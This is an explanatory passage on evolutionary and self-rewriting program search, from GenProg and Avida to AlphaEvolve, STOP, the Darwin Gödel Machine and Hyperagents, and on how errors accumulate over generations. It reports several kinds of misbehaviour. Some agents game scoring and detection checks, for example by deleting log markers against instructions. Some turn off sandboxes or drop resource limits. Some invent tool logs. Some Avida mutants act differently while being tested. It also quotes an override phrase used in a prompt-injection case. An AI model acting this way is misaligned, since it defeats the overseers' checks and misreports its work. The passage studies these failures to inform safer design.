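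Of the 110 patches that did pass, 104 amounted to a single deletion or a single instruction to leave a function or the program early. Often only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature made that test pass. In libtiff, the patches for one defect removed a faulty check on the size of numbers, which reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, which can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, both slightly more than GenProg.

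GenProg did not produce correct repairs even with better tests. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again on the same defects. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches. One possible explanation is that the kinds of change GenProg makes could not produce a correct patch for these defects. Another is that selection could not favor partial repairs, because most of the faulty programs failed exactly one test and a half-finished repair therefore scored no better than the original.

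A rival system, Prophet, uses the tests but also ranks candidate patches by features it learned from successful human repairs. It produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects.

### Evolution without a stated goal

A designer can also leave out the fitness function. Programs then compete for processor time and memory, and those that copy themselves successfully persist. The biologist Thomas Ray built the best-known early system of this kind, Tierra, in 1990. He wrote an 80-instruction program that did nothing but copy itself, and placed it in the memory of a simulated computer. The simulator gave each copy a share of processor time, occasionally flipped a bit or made a copying error, and removed old programs when the memory filled up.

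In Ray's simulated computer, shorter programs copied themselves faster, so they spread. Some programs of 45 instructions had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's copying code instead; Ray called them parasites. Programs that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by programs that took the parasites' processor time. The shortest program that could copy itself had 22 instructions. Ray had neither written nor asked for any of these programs. It is hard to say whether they went against his intention, because he wanted to see what would evolve when nobody set a target. His control came from the rules of the simulated computer, whose instructions a real processor could not execute.

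Avida, which Charles Ofria and his colleagues began in 1993, extends this scheme by giving more processor time to programs that perform small calculations, so they copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how such programs cope with high mutation rates, without improvements in copying speed affecting the experiment. He therefore made the system pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent.

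Lehman and colleagues report that copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise, and Ofria realized that something was wrong. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some mutants stopped copying when they received those numbers, so they looked harmless and passed the test, then copied themselves quickly everywhere else. The programs didn't need to understand that they were being tested, because the test removed every fast mutant that kept copying during it.

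Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those the programs received outside it. Copying rates still rose, though less, because mutants now performed the useful calculations only some of the time. A mutant that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and the survivors went on to copy faster than their ancestors. Measuring programs in their normal environment finally worked. The system tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed any program that was about to outpace its ancestors.

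### Language models as the source of variation

Most random changes ruin a program. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose the changes instead. The user supplies a plain-language description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate program. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs so far into a prompt, a language model writes altered versions, and the evaluator's scores determine which of these go into later prompts. FunSearch, its 2023 predecessor, evolved a single function of up to twenty lines and needed millions of proposals. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve works on hundreds of lines and can manage with thousands of proposals.

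Designers can now influence the search through the prompt as well as the evaluator, because the model can read a description of the problem and has learned from a great deal of human code. Georgiev and colleagues found that experts in a problem always got much better results than other users. On one problem, AlphaEvolve kept finding weak constructions until they told it that a better one was possible, and then it improved immediately. But the prompt affects only what the model proposes, and the evaluator still determines which programs survive.

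Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results with several kinds of evaluator. A bred rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A change to an arithmetic circuit went into a forthcoming chip after the circuit was verified to still compute the same function. A faster way of dividing up matrix multiplications sped up one component of Gemini, Google's language model, by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so a program bred by AlphaEvolve now helps slightly to produce the next version of those models.

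AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Anyone can verify this exactly by multiplying out the formulas. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) extends the result with a method that uses 48 multiplications and 204 other operations and works in any number system that allows division by 2. The count of multiplications is exact but only a proxy for speed, and the paper does not claim that the method runs faster on a real computer.

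Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The group also reported reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Terence Tao (2025), in the blog post *math discovery at scale*, describes an example from a search for polygons in which every corner has four others at equal distances from it. The evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve then produced polygons with many corners in almost the same place, so unequal distances passed as equal.

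Another case involved logic puzzles about which door hides a prize. The bred programs could question a cheaper language model, which answered under rules about when to tell the truth. Readers of Tao's post quoted a passage from the paper showing one question that got a perfect score without any logic. It began by announcing a "critical system override", followed by instructions to ignore all earlier rules and answer truthfully, and then asked about the door.

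Open-source systems of the same design have followed, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four others, covering over 10,000 programs. Some of their findings suggest that the process is less inventive than the headline scores imply. The most common change was adjusting a number, and about 30% of the lines added in a typical run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent. On the mathematical tasks, the researchers took 15 mid-run programs and tuned their numbers with an ordinary optimiser. In 13 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the whole run.

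### Held-out tests, exact checks and reading

A designer can guard against this by keeping some tests out of the selection and using them only on the winner, as with the price at 3 kg. Pelleriti and colleagues did this with programming contest problems. The search used scores from public tests, and the researchers then rescored the best programs on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, so their gains on the public tests did not carry over. On one problem, OpenEvolve's changes gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

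Private tests work only as long as they play no part in selection. If the designer runs the search twenty times and keeps the winner that does best on the private tests, she has made them part of the fitness function. Private tests also miss a fault if they leave out the same check as the public tests. For example, if both sets check only that a sorting program's output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes every test. To catch it, at least one test must check that all the numbers are still there.

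An exact check can close such gaps. Tao recommends using exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible error, and always basing the score on the worst case. For the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can turn a corner in a corridor, his group's evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. If it had checked only separate moments, the sofa could have cut through the wall between them. With the stricter evaluator, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known sofa and found new ones for variants of the problem.

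An exact check takes a great deal of work even in mathematics, where the goal is already precisely defined. Georgiev and colleagues got a formal, machine-checked proof for one family of constructions in three dimensions. In four and five dimensions, the proofs were too hard for the proving software, so the team checked them by hand. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users of AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that led it to valid solutions. The rule for assigning jobs in Google's data centres can't have an exact check of this kind, because its value depends on jobs that nobody has submitted yet.

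The remaining safeguard is to read the winning program. This suits the job-assignment rule, which is ordinary code, and Google DeepMind counts it as an advantage that engineers can understand, debug and predict it. Other programs are harder to read. Georgiev and colleagues mostly bred programs that search for a mathematical object, and these were hard to interpret, although people could study the object itself. What a reader learns from one program may also not apply to others. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had each produced a new best program during a run and repeated each one ten times. They almost never got the same program back, and the replacements typically reached about three quarters of the original score.

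Programmers who read a patch can also miss its errors. Before Qi and colleagues re-examined GenProg's patches, another group asked programmers questions about code containing them and found that the patches were at least as easy to maintain as human ones. Qi and colleagues found no sign in the published study that any of the programmers had noticed that patches were wrong. A patch that deletes a check leaves short, tidy code, so a reader has to know what was deleted to see the error.

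Reading the winning program comes too late to prevent anything a losing candidate does while the evaluator runs it. The program that deleted GenProg's target files did so during scoring, which changed the scores of other candidates.

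## Agents that rewrite their own code

GenProg and AlphaEvolve modify programs that a user gives them, but they don't change their own search code. An agent built on a language model can also modify its own code. Its scaffold is ordinary source code, so an agent that can fix faults in a Python project can edit the scaffold too. The edited version becomes the successor when it starts running.

In the main systems described here, the model's weights never change. Most of the designers also did not let the agent modify the outer loop, the code that selects, tests and stores successors. The designers' control depends largely on which parts of the system they let the agent modify.

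### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, described an early system of this kind. Its main part is an improver, a program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns one. The researchers wrote the first improver, which simply scores each version and returns the best. An improver is itself a program, so it can also work on its own source code, provided there is a score for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues called this score the meta-utility:

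```
meta-utility of I = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over all practice tasks (u, s)
```

Here s is a task's starting program, u is the function that scores programs for that task, and L is the language model. I(u, s, L) is the program that the improver I makes out of s. If an improver turns five starting programs into programs that score 58, 60, 61, 62 and 64%, its meta-utility is 61%. The loop is short:

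1. Give the current improver its own source code to improve, with the meta-utility as the score.
2. Make whatever program it returns the current improver.
3. Repeat for a set number of rounds.

The second step has no check that a successor must pass. The first improver picks the candidate with the best meta-utility, but this selection rule is part of its own code, so a successor can use a different one. The designers fixed only the model, the scoring functions and the number of rounds.

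The main test used strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. Some of the labels are wrong, and a program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average result over five runs rose during the first few rounds. One of the resulting improvers also beat the original on five other tasks. On random logical formulas, for example, it raised the score from 21.2% to 75.1%.

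With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models, the average result fell. Only 12% of the runs with GPT-3.5 produced a gain of at least 3%, although its first improver started slightly ahead of GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed improving programs by replacing random pieces of text, with a low probability for each line. This often left short programs intact, so it looked harmless on the practice tasks, but it damaged the improver's longer code. The damaged improver then had to produce the next one. All three models are now obsolete, but the loop would have the same weakness with a better model, because it never goes back to an earlier version.

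Zelikman and colleagues limited how often an improver could call the model and the scoring function. When they didn't strictly enforce the limits, most programs stayed within them at first, but those that exceeded them scored better, so the improver kept those. Later versions often dropped the written limits as a "simplification", so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the score, outside the code that the model was rewriting.

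The researchers also measured how often the models tried to bypass the sandbox, which restricts what code can do. The scoring function normally ran code inside it, but a setting could turn it off. Each model wrote 10,000 revisions of the first improver, and the researchers searched these for two pieces of text that indicate code running outside the sandbox. At least one appeared in 0.42% of GPT-4's revisions and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. When the code included a comment warning against changing the setting, the rates were 0.46% and 0.17%, small increases that could be due to chance. Comments in the flagged revisions typically gave efficiency as the reason for turning the sandbox off. At a rate of 0.42%, or about one program in 240, a search that generates thousands of programs would probably include several that bypass the sandbox.

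The scores also needed protection, because in an early version a program could return its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring function would then compute an accuracy of more than 1,000%.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took selection out of the code that successors can rewrite. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proofs. It starts with an archive that contains one coding agent, a scaffold around Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In the experiment on the SWE-bench benchmark, each iteration worked as follows:

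1. The outer loop chooses a parent from the archive.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that it failed, and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The outer loop tests the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the best two in the archive gets another 140.
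5. The outer loop adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score.

About half the children passed the last step. To choose parents, the outer loop gives every agent in the archive a weight:

```
weight = 1 / (1 + e^(-10 × (score - 0.5)))  ×  1 / (1 + number of working children)
```

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so the loop is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent. Every agent keeps some chance of being chosen unless its score is perfect. This proved useful because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents.

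SWE-bench consists of bug reports and feature requests from real Python projects, and an agent solves one when its code passes the project's own tests. Polyglot has smaller exercises in several programming languages. After 80 iterations, the best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench, up from the original agent's 20.0%, and 30.7% on Polyglot, up from 14.2%. These results date from 2025 and depend on models that companies have since replaced.

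Two control runs tested the effects of self-improvement and the archive separately. In the first, the original agent did all the editing, so improved agents never edited their successors. This run reached 39.0% on SWE-bench. The second kept only the newest working agent instead of an archive, and reached 23.0%. On a 50-task subset of Polyglot, the full system scored 38.0%, while the controls scored 28.0% and 14.0% respectively. Most of the gain on SWE-bench was therefore possible without self-improvement, and the archive mattered more than self-improvement did.

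The changes were easy to understand. One agent had an editing tool that could only overwrite whole files, and replaced it with one that could change a single passage. Others began making several attempts at a task and using a model to pick the best. Zhang and colleagues argue that such improvements are general, and the best SWE-bench agent supports this. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, it scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the starting agent. The Polyglot results support the claim only weakly. The best agent there gained over 16 points with o3-mini, the model used to test agents during the search, but little more than one point with either of two Claude models.

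The agents could not change the archive, the choice of parents or the benchmark tests. Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts of the outer loop mainly to save computing, since a search over outer loops might cost exponentially more than the roughly $22,000 they estimated for one SWE-bench run. They note that the outer loop is also code, so a coding agent could in principle edit it.

### Invented logs and missing markers

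When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result instead of running the command. In one log it listed six tests as having passed in 0.001 seconds, though none had run. The invented log then became part of the text the model worked from, so the agent went on as if its changes had passed. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, counts this as reward hacking. That label seems too broad, because the benchmark's own tests set the score and an invented log can't make them pass. If anything, the log probably lowered the agent's score by misinforming it about its work.

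A clearer case came when the researchers tried to have the system fix this fault. They ran it for 150 iterations with a new score and tested each agent on only three tasks. An agent could get up to one point for logs without invented tool use. If its logs contained no invented tool use, it could get up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model.

To detect invented tool runs, the researchers had the scaffold write special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated earlier log entries would copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text showed that it had invented the run. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code from them during self-modification. The agents cheated more often when the checking code was visible.

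One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with an honest partial solution. Agents in its lineage had improved the records of tool use and tried removing invented results from the model's text. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Against the instructions, it had replaced the markers that the checker looked for with a different log format. The checker found no markers in the model's text and reported no invented results, although the model could still invent them. Selection by this score would rank the second agent above the first.

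The recorded lineage made the cause easy to find. The archive stores every agent with its parent, and the system keeps the lines that each modification removed or added. To trace the perfect score, the researchers had to read only two modifications, and the second deleted the lines that wrote the markers. Sakana AI credits this record with catching the problem quickly, but adds that preventing such cheating needs more work. The record is also useful only to a reader who knows what the deleted lines were for. The same search would take much longer after fifty modifications that each altered the log a little.

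Here the boundary between fixed and editable code was in the wrong place. The agents could not access the checker, but it relied on markers produced by their own code, which they could edit.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores on the assumption that a better coder will produce better successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption and found it weak. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, they compared the measure that guides each system's choice of parents with the best score that later appeared among an agent's descendants. The correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For SICA it was 0.444. (SICA is an agent that edits its entire codebase, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the first of its kind, and it always builds on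 its best version so far.)

The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its whole clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

```
rating = tests passed by the agent and its descendants
         / tests taken by the agent and its descendants
```

Suppose one agent passes 12 of its 20 tests, but its descendants pass only 8 of 40. Its combined rating is 20/60, or 33%. Another agent passes only 8 of 20, but its descendants pass 26 of 40, so its rating is 34/60, or 57%. The search will usually modify the second agent next, although the first is better at coding. The choice is partly random, but becomes less so as the budget runs out. The search also runs tests one at a time, so a new agent that performs badly doesn't use up fifty of them.

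This rating correlated much better with later success, at 0.778. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant when they computed it. The advantage depends partly on how agents are weighted. If every agent counts equally, regardless of how many tests its rating is based on, the correlations on the same tasks are 0.512 for the new rating and 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

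The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine started from the same agent, which scored 40%, and each had 800 test runs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%. On 60 tasks that is 34 solved against 32, too small a difference to prove much. The difference in computing time is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, though this result also reflects the time when it was obtained. The improved agent also solved 40.1% of a set of tasks that were new to it, up from 34.8%.

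Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to each agent's true potential could do what Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would do. Their proof assumes, among other things, that finding proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent matters. The actual system has only an estimate of that potential, so the Gödel machine's guarantee does not apply to it.

The new rule changes what the search rewards, but it doesn't widen what an agent may edit. A score on coding tasks measures the agent itself, while a clade's rating measures programs that the agent's successors wrote, so the designer can't check the rating by reading the agent. The rule could also spread the benefit of cheating. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that games the tests raises only its own chance of becoming a parent. Under the clade rule, it also raises the rating of all its ancestors, and the search then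 produces more of their descendants. However, one lucky or cheating agent has less effect on the rating of a large clade with many honest results.

### Editing the procedure that edits

In step 2 of the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 proposes an improvement by following instructions that Zhang and Hu's group wrote and the agents can't alter. Among other things, the instructions require improvements that would help with any project and forbid a type of endless loop that could leave the agent stuck. The instructions also suit only coding. Getting better at coding may make an agent better at rewriting itself, which probably isn't true of getting better at writing poems.

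*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent solves the problems, and the meta agent modifies the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent has hardly any instructions beyond permission to modify any part of the code. It has access to the archive's past results and the number of iterations remaining. The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents stay fixed.

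On the Polyglot coding benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly as much as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. They did better than it outside coding. After 100 iterations, their median score was 0.710 for predicting whether conferences had accepted a research paper and 0.372 for writing scoring functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0 on both tasks. When people rewrote its fixed instructions for these tasks, it reached 0.590 and 0.348, and the remaining gap to hyperagents was not statistically significant. Hyperagents did not need this human rewriting. Part of their progress on the paper task came from learning the required answer format, since the starting agent had scored zero because it didn't follow that format.

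A transfer experiment tested the meta agent separately. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots and had them produce programs that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With the meta agent frozen, the transferred hyperagents made a median gain of 0.630 in 50 iterations, while the original meta agent gained nothing. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. So the procedure for making changes had improved, and the improvement carried over to a different task. The transfer mainly saved time, since after 200 iterations of self-modification the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance.

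Some of these improvements were tools for keeping records. One hyperagent wrote code to track scores across generations, and another feature stored notes for later versions. According to one note, the previous change had overcorrected, so the program now accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy on them had dropped from 61% to 52%. A later note proposed stricter grounds for rejection. Reading such notes can help a designer, but she didn't write them, and later versions of the program act on them.

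A designer who uses hyperagents gives up instructions that apply to every generation. The Darwin Gödel Machine has one such instruction, that improvements be general, but in a hyperagent it would be part of the editable code. Any version could delete it, as versions of the Self-Taught Optimizer deleted their limits. The designer has to put any requirement she wants to hold for all generations into the tests or the outer loop.

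### Fixed and editable outer loops

| System | What successors may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver, including how it picks its replacement | Model, scoring functions, number of rounds |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Model, instructions for proposing changes, tests, archive, choice of parents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Model, tests, the rules for choosing which agents to modify and test |
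| Hyperagents | The agent and the procedure that modifies it | Model, tests, archive, choice of parents in the main experiments |

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the Darwin Gödel Machine, treating the agents' code and the archive as changeable state, and the model, code projects and test results as external resources. If those resources don't change, a fixed program with access to them could simulate the entire process, including every self-edit. Self-editing therefore doesn't enable the system to solve problems that no fixed program with the same resources could solve. This does little to help predict the system's behavior, because the obvious way to simulate the process is to run it.

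Some parts of an outer loop are more dangerous to let a successor edit than others. A successor that can edit how parents are chosen could steer the search towards its own descendants, but the scores would still measure the same thing. Zhang and Zhao's group has run preliminary experiments of this kind. Editing the tests could let a successor give itself a perfect score, and a search that keeps high scorers would then spread that edit. The missing markers were a small example of this problem, even though the agent had no access to the checker itself.

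Hyperagents never see the final test tasks, so they can't game the reported results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hyperagents can still game the tests used during the search. The researchers consider a fixed outer loop good for stability and safety, but they also list it as a limitation and propose letting future agents edit both selection and evaluation. The earlier paper by Zhang and colleagues instead suggests a part of the system that no agent can modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

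Some agents leave less room for any outer loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a task. A new tool can then affect the user's project before anyone has benchmarked the agent that wrote it.

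## How errors add up over generations

A fault that is rare in any single update can become likely over hundreds of them. Drift is a departure from the designer's intention that grows over generations. It can happen in three ways: copying can damage a program, a check on new versions can let a harmful change through, and selection can favour versions that score higher but do the intended task less well.

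### Inheriting a changed description

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed, on paper, a machine that builds copies of itself. It contains a constructor, which can build any machine from a description, and a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it. A controller runs the constructor to build a new machine, then runs the copier to duplicate the description and puts the duplicate in the new machine. The description is used first as instructions and then as text to copy, so it doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

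If one symbol of the description changes, the constructor builds the altered machine, the copier duplicates the altered text, and later generations receive both. Damage to the machine itself usually ends with that machine, because its constructor still works from an intact description. The exception is damage that changes how the constructor reads descriptions. Thompson's compiler is an example, because its machine code passes on a property that its source text doesn't contain.

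Von Neumann also allowed the description to include extra machinery that plays no part in reproduction. A change to the constructor, copier or controller will probably leave the offspring unable to reproduce, so the fault dies out, but a change to the extra machinery passes to all the descendants. This is bad for a designer, because the faults that persist are in the machinery that does the useful work.

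### The error threshold

Suppose a description has L symbols, and each has a chance μ of coming out wrong, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect copy is:

```
Q = (1 - μ)^L
```

With 1,000 symbols and an error rate of 0.001, a copy contains one error on average, and Q, the probability of an error-free copy, is about 0.37. The same formula applies to a method that the weaker model proposed in the Self-Taught Optimizer experiments, which changes each line of a program with a low probability. If that probability is 1%, a 20-line program has an 82% chance of staying unchanged, and a 200-line program has a 13% chance.

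Selection can make up for some of these losses. The chemist Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, worked out how much, for molecules that copy themselves. Let σ be the number of copies the original makes in the time a faulty version makes one. Only a share Q of the original's copies are perfect, so the original holds its place in the population if:

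```
σ × Q > 1
```

With Q at 0.37, σ has to exceed 2.7 for the original to persist. If faulty versions never turn back into the original, and all versions break down at the same rate, the original's share of the population settles at (σQ - 1)/(σ - 1). That is about 16% when σ is 4 and 5% when σ is 3. When σ is 2, the original disappears, even though it copies itself twice as fast as any faulty version.

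The same condition limits the length of the description to about ln σ / μ symbols. At an error rate of 0.001, the limit is roughly 2,300 symbols for an original that copies itself ten times as fast as its rivals, and 4,600 for one that copies itself a hundred times as fast. Cutting the error rate to a tenth helps much more, because it allows a description ten times as long.

Crossing the error threshold does not necessarily kill the population. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) explain the crossing as competition between two types. Each type's replacement rate is its number of offspring times the share that are intact, meaning free of harmful mutations. An original with 3 offspring, 40% of them intact, has a replacement rate of 1.2. A slower type with 2 offspring, 80% of them intact, has a rate of 1.6 and takes over. Both rates are above 1, so the population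 keeps growing. A designer who checks only that the successors still run and reproduce would not notice that the original type had been replaced.

Whether the loss is sudden depends on how much each fault lowers fitness. In Eigen's simplest case, one perfect sequence has an advantage and all others are equally bad. *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013) shows that there is no sharp threshold if each additional fault lowers fitness by the same amount. The population then gets steadily worse as the error rate rises.

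Musso and Feverati (2011), in *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*, looked for the error threshold in evolving programs. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that follows a table of instructions for reading and writing symbols on a tape. They bred populations of 300 such machines for 50,000 generations, scoring each machine by how well its output matched the binary digits of π. Each instruction has three entries: what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. If each entry changes with probability p, a machine that uses N instructions stays intact with probability Q = (1 - p)<sup>3N</sup>. The machines competed in pairs and the winner left two copies, so a good design could at most double in a generation and needed a Q above one half to persist.

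The calculated limit is about 635 working instructions at a mutation rate of 0.000364 per entry, and only 31 at the highest rate tested, 0.00735. Over 3,740 runs, the best machines seldom exceeded the limit for their mutation rate. The highest average score, only 50.6 out of a possible 125, came at the intermediate rate of 0.000364. Lower rates produced too little variation for selection to act on. A designer who relies on random variation for improvement therefore can't simply reduce the error rate to zero.

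### Copying from the last copy or from the original

Eigen's threshold applies when each generation copies the one before it. Without selection, even a very low error rate eventually corrupts such a chain, because the chance that the copy in generation n is still perfect is Q<sup>n</sup>, where Q is the chance that a single copy is made without error. With 1,000 symbols and an error rate of one in a million per symbol, a single copy is perfect 99.9% of the time, but after a thousand generations the chance falls to 37%.

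If every copy comes from a protected original instead, the thousandth copy has the same 99.9% chance of being perfect as the first. No copy inherits another's errors, so selection does not need to compensate for any build-up. The parcel company copies this way as long as one generator produces the program for every branch. Once each branch's program runs its own copy of the generator, each new copy comes from the previous one.

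A self-improving program would lose its improvements if it went back to the original each time. But the designer can store the original along with a list of accepted changes and rebuild each version from these. This stops copying errors from accumulating, though any harmful change on the list will be in every later version.

### Harmful changes that pass the gate

Let d be the share of proposed updates that are harmful, and c the share of harmful updates that the gate catches. An update is then both harmful and accepted with probability d(1 - c). If the updates are independent of one another:

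```
chance of no harmful change in n proposed updates = (1 - d(1 - c))^n
```

Suppose 2% of proposals are harmful and the gate catches 90% of those. Each proposal then has a 0.2% chance of introducing a harmful change. The chance of getting through 100 proposals without a harmful change is about 82%, compared with 13% without the gate. After 1,000 proposals, the chance with the gate is also about 13%, so the gate allows ten times as many proposals for the same risk. The designer would need a gate that catches 99.95% of harmful proposals to have a 99% chance of no harmful change in 1,000 proposals.

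The formula counts proposals, which matters if the gate also rejects good ones. A gate that accepts 10% of good proposals and 10% of harmful ones catches 90% of the harmful updates, but 2% of the updates it accepts are still harmful, the same share as with no gate. The chance of having avoided harm after 100 accepted updates is 13% with or without the gate, although reaching that number takes longer with it.

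Designers often add more checks. If three checks each catch 90% of harmful updates and their misses are independent, only one in a thousand harmful updates gets past all three. The chance of no harm in 100 proposals rises from 82% to 99.8%. But if all three checks miss the same tenth of harmful updates, the chance stays at 82%. For example, three test suites based on the parcel company's price table will all accept the £90 that the clerk typed instead of £9. Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if an update that gets past one check is no more likely than other harmful updates to get past the next.

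Even a small blind spot shared by every check limits how much adding more checks can help. If every check misses the same 5% of harmful updates, the chance of avoiding harm can't exceed about 90% over 100 proposals or 37% over 1,000, however many checks with that blind spot the designer adds. Checks written by different people can still share blind spots. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults were independent.

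The updates may not be independent either. Each version proposes the next, so an accepted change can make later proposals worse and raise d. The gate can also catch a smaller share of bad changes with repeated use, as happened in Avida, where the test deleted the fast mutants it could detect while the ones it couldn't detect kept multiplying. The catch rate a designer measures on the first hundred proposals may therefore be too high for the next hundred.

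### A rising score and falling performance

Drift can also happen when the gate makes no mistakes by its own standard. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a program with 2k tasks. The true score is the number of tasks the program would solve with unlimited time. The gate uses a time-limited score, the number of tasks solved before a deadline, and accepts an update exactly when this score rises. The paper also proves limits on what automatic gates can decide when programs may run forever, but the deadline removes that difficulty here.

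With k = 3 there are six tasks. Suppose the deadline is 10 seconds and a slow answer takes 11.

| Version | Fast correct answers | Slow correct answers | Wrong answers | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow, correct answer enough to meet the deadline and makes another slow, correct answer wrong. The gate's score includes the gain but not the loss, because the second answer already counted as a failure for missing the deadline. Over k updates, the time-limited score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. None of the programs inspects the gate or tries to deceive it.

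A single update can also do all the damage. The same gate would accept a first update that answers one task quickly and gets the other five wrong, which would cut the true score from 6 to 1. However, the true score can never fall below the time-limited score, because any task solved before the deadline counts towards both. Once the two scores are equal, any further accepted update must raise both. Many other proxies, such as the one that GenProg's file-deleting program defeated, set no such lower limit on the true score.

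Moser and colleagues constructed their programs for the proof and deliberately added a delay to each slow answer, so the example shows that this kind of drift is possible, but not how often it occurs. A well-known experiment with viral RNA provides evidence that selection does make such trades. Schuster and Stadler (2007), in *Early Replicons*, describe how Sol Spiegelman's group put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it. At regular intervals, the group moved a small sample into fresh solution, so the molecules that were copied fastest came to dominate.

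Over series of up to a hundred transfers, the rate of RNA synthesis increased by orders of magnitude, and the RNA shrank from 4,220 symbols to little more than 200. In nature the RNA also has to encode four proteins and fit into a virus particle, but in the tube it only had to be recognized by the enzyme and copied quickly. The parts needed only for the other functions were extra machinery in von Neumann's sense, and selection removed them.

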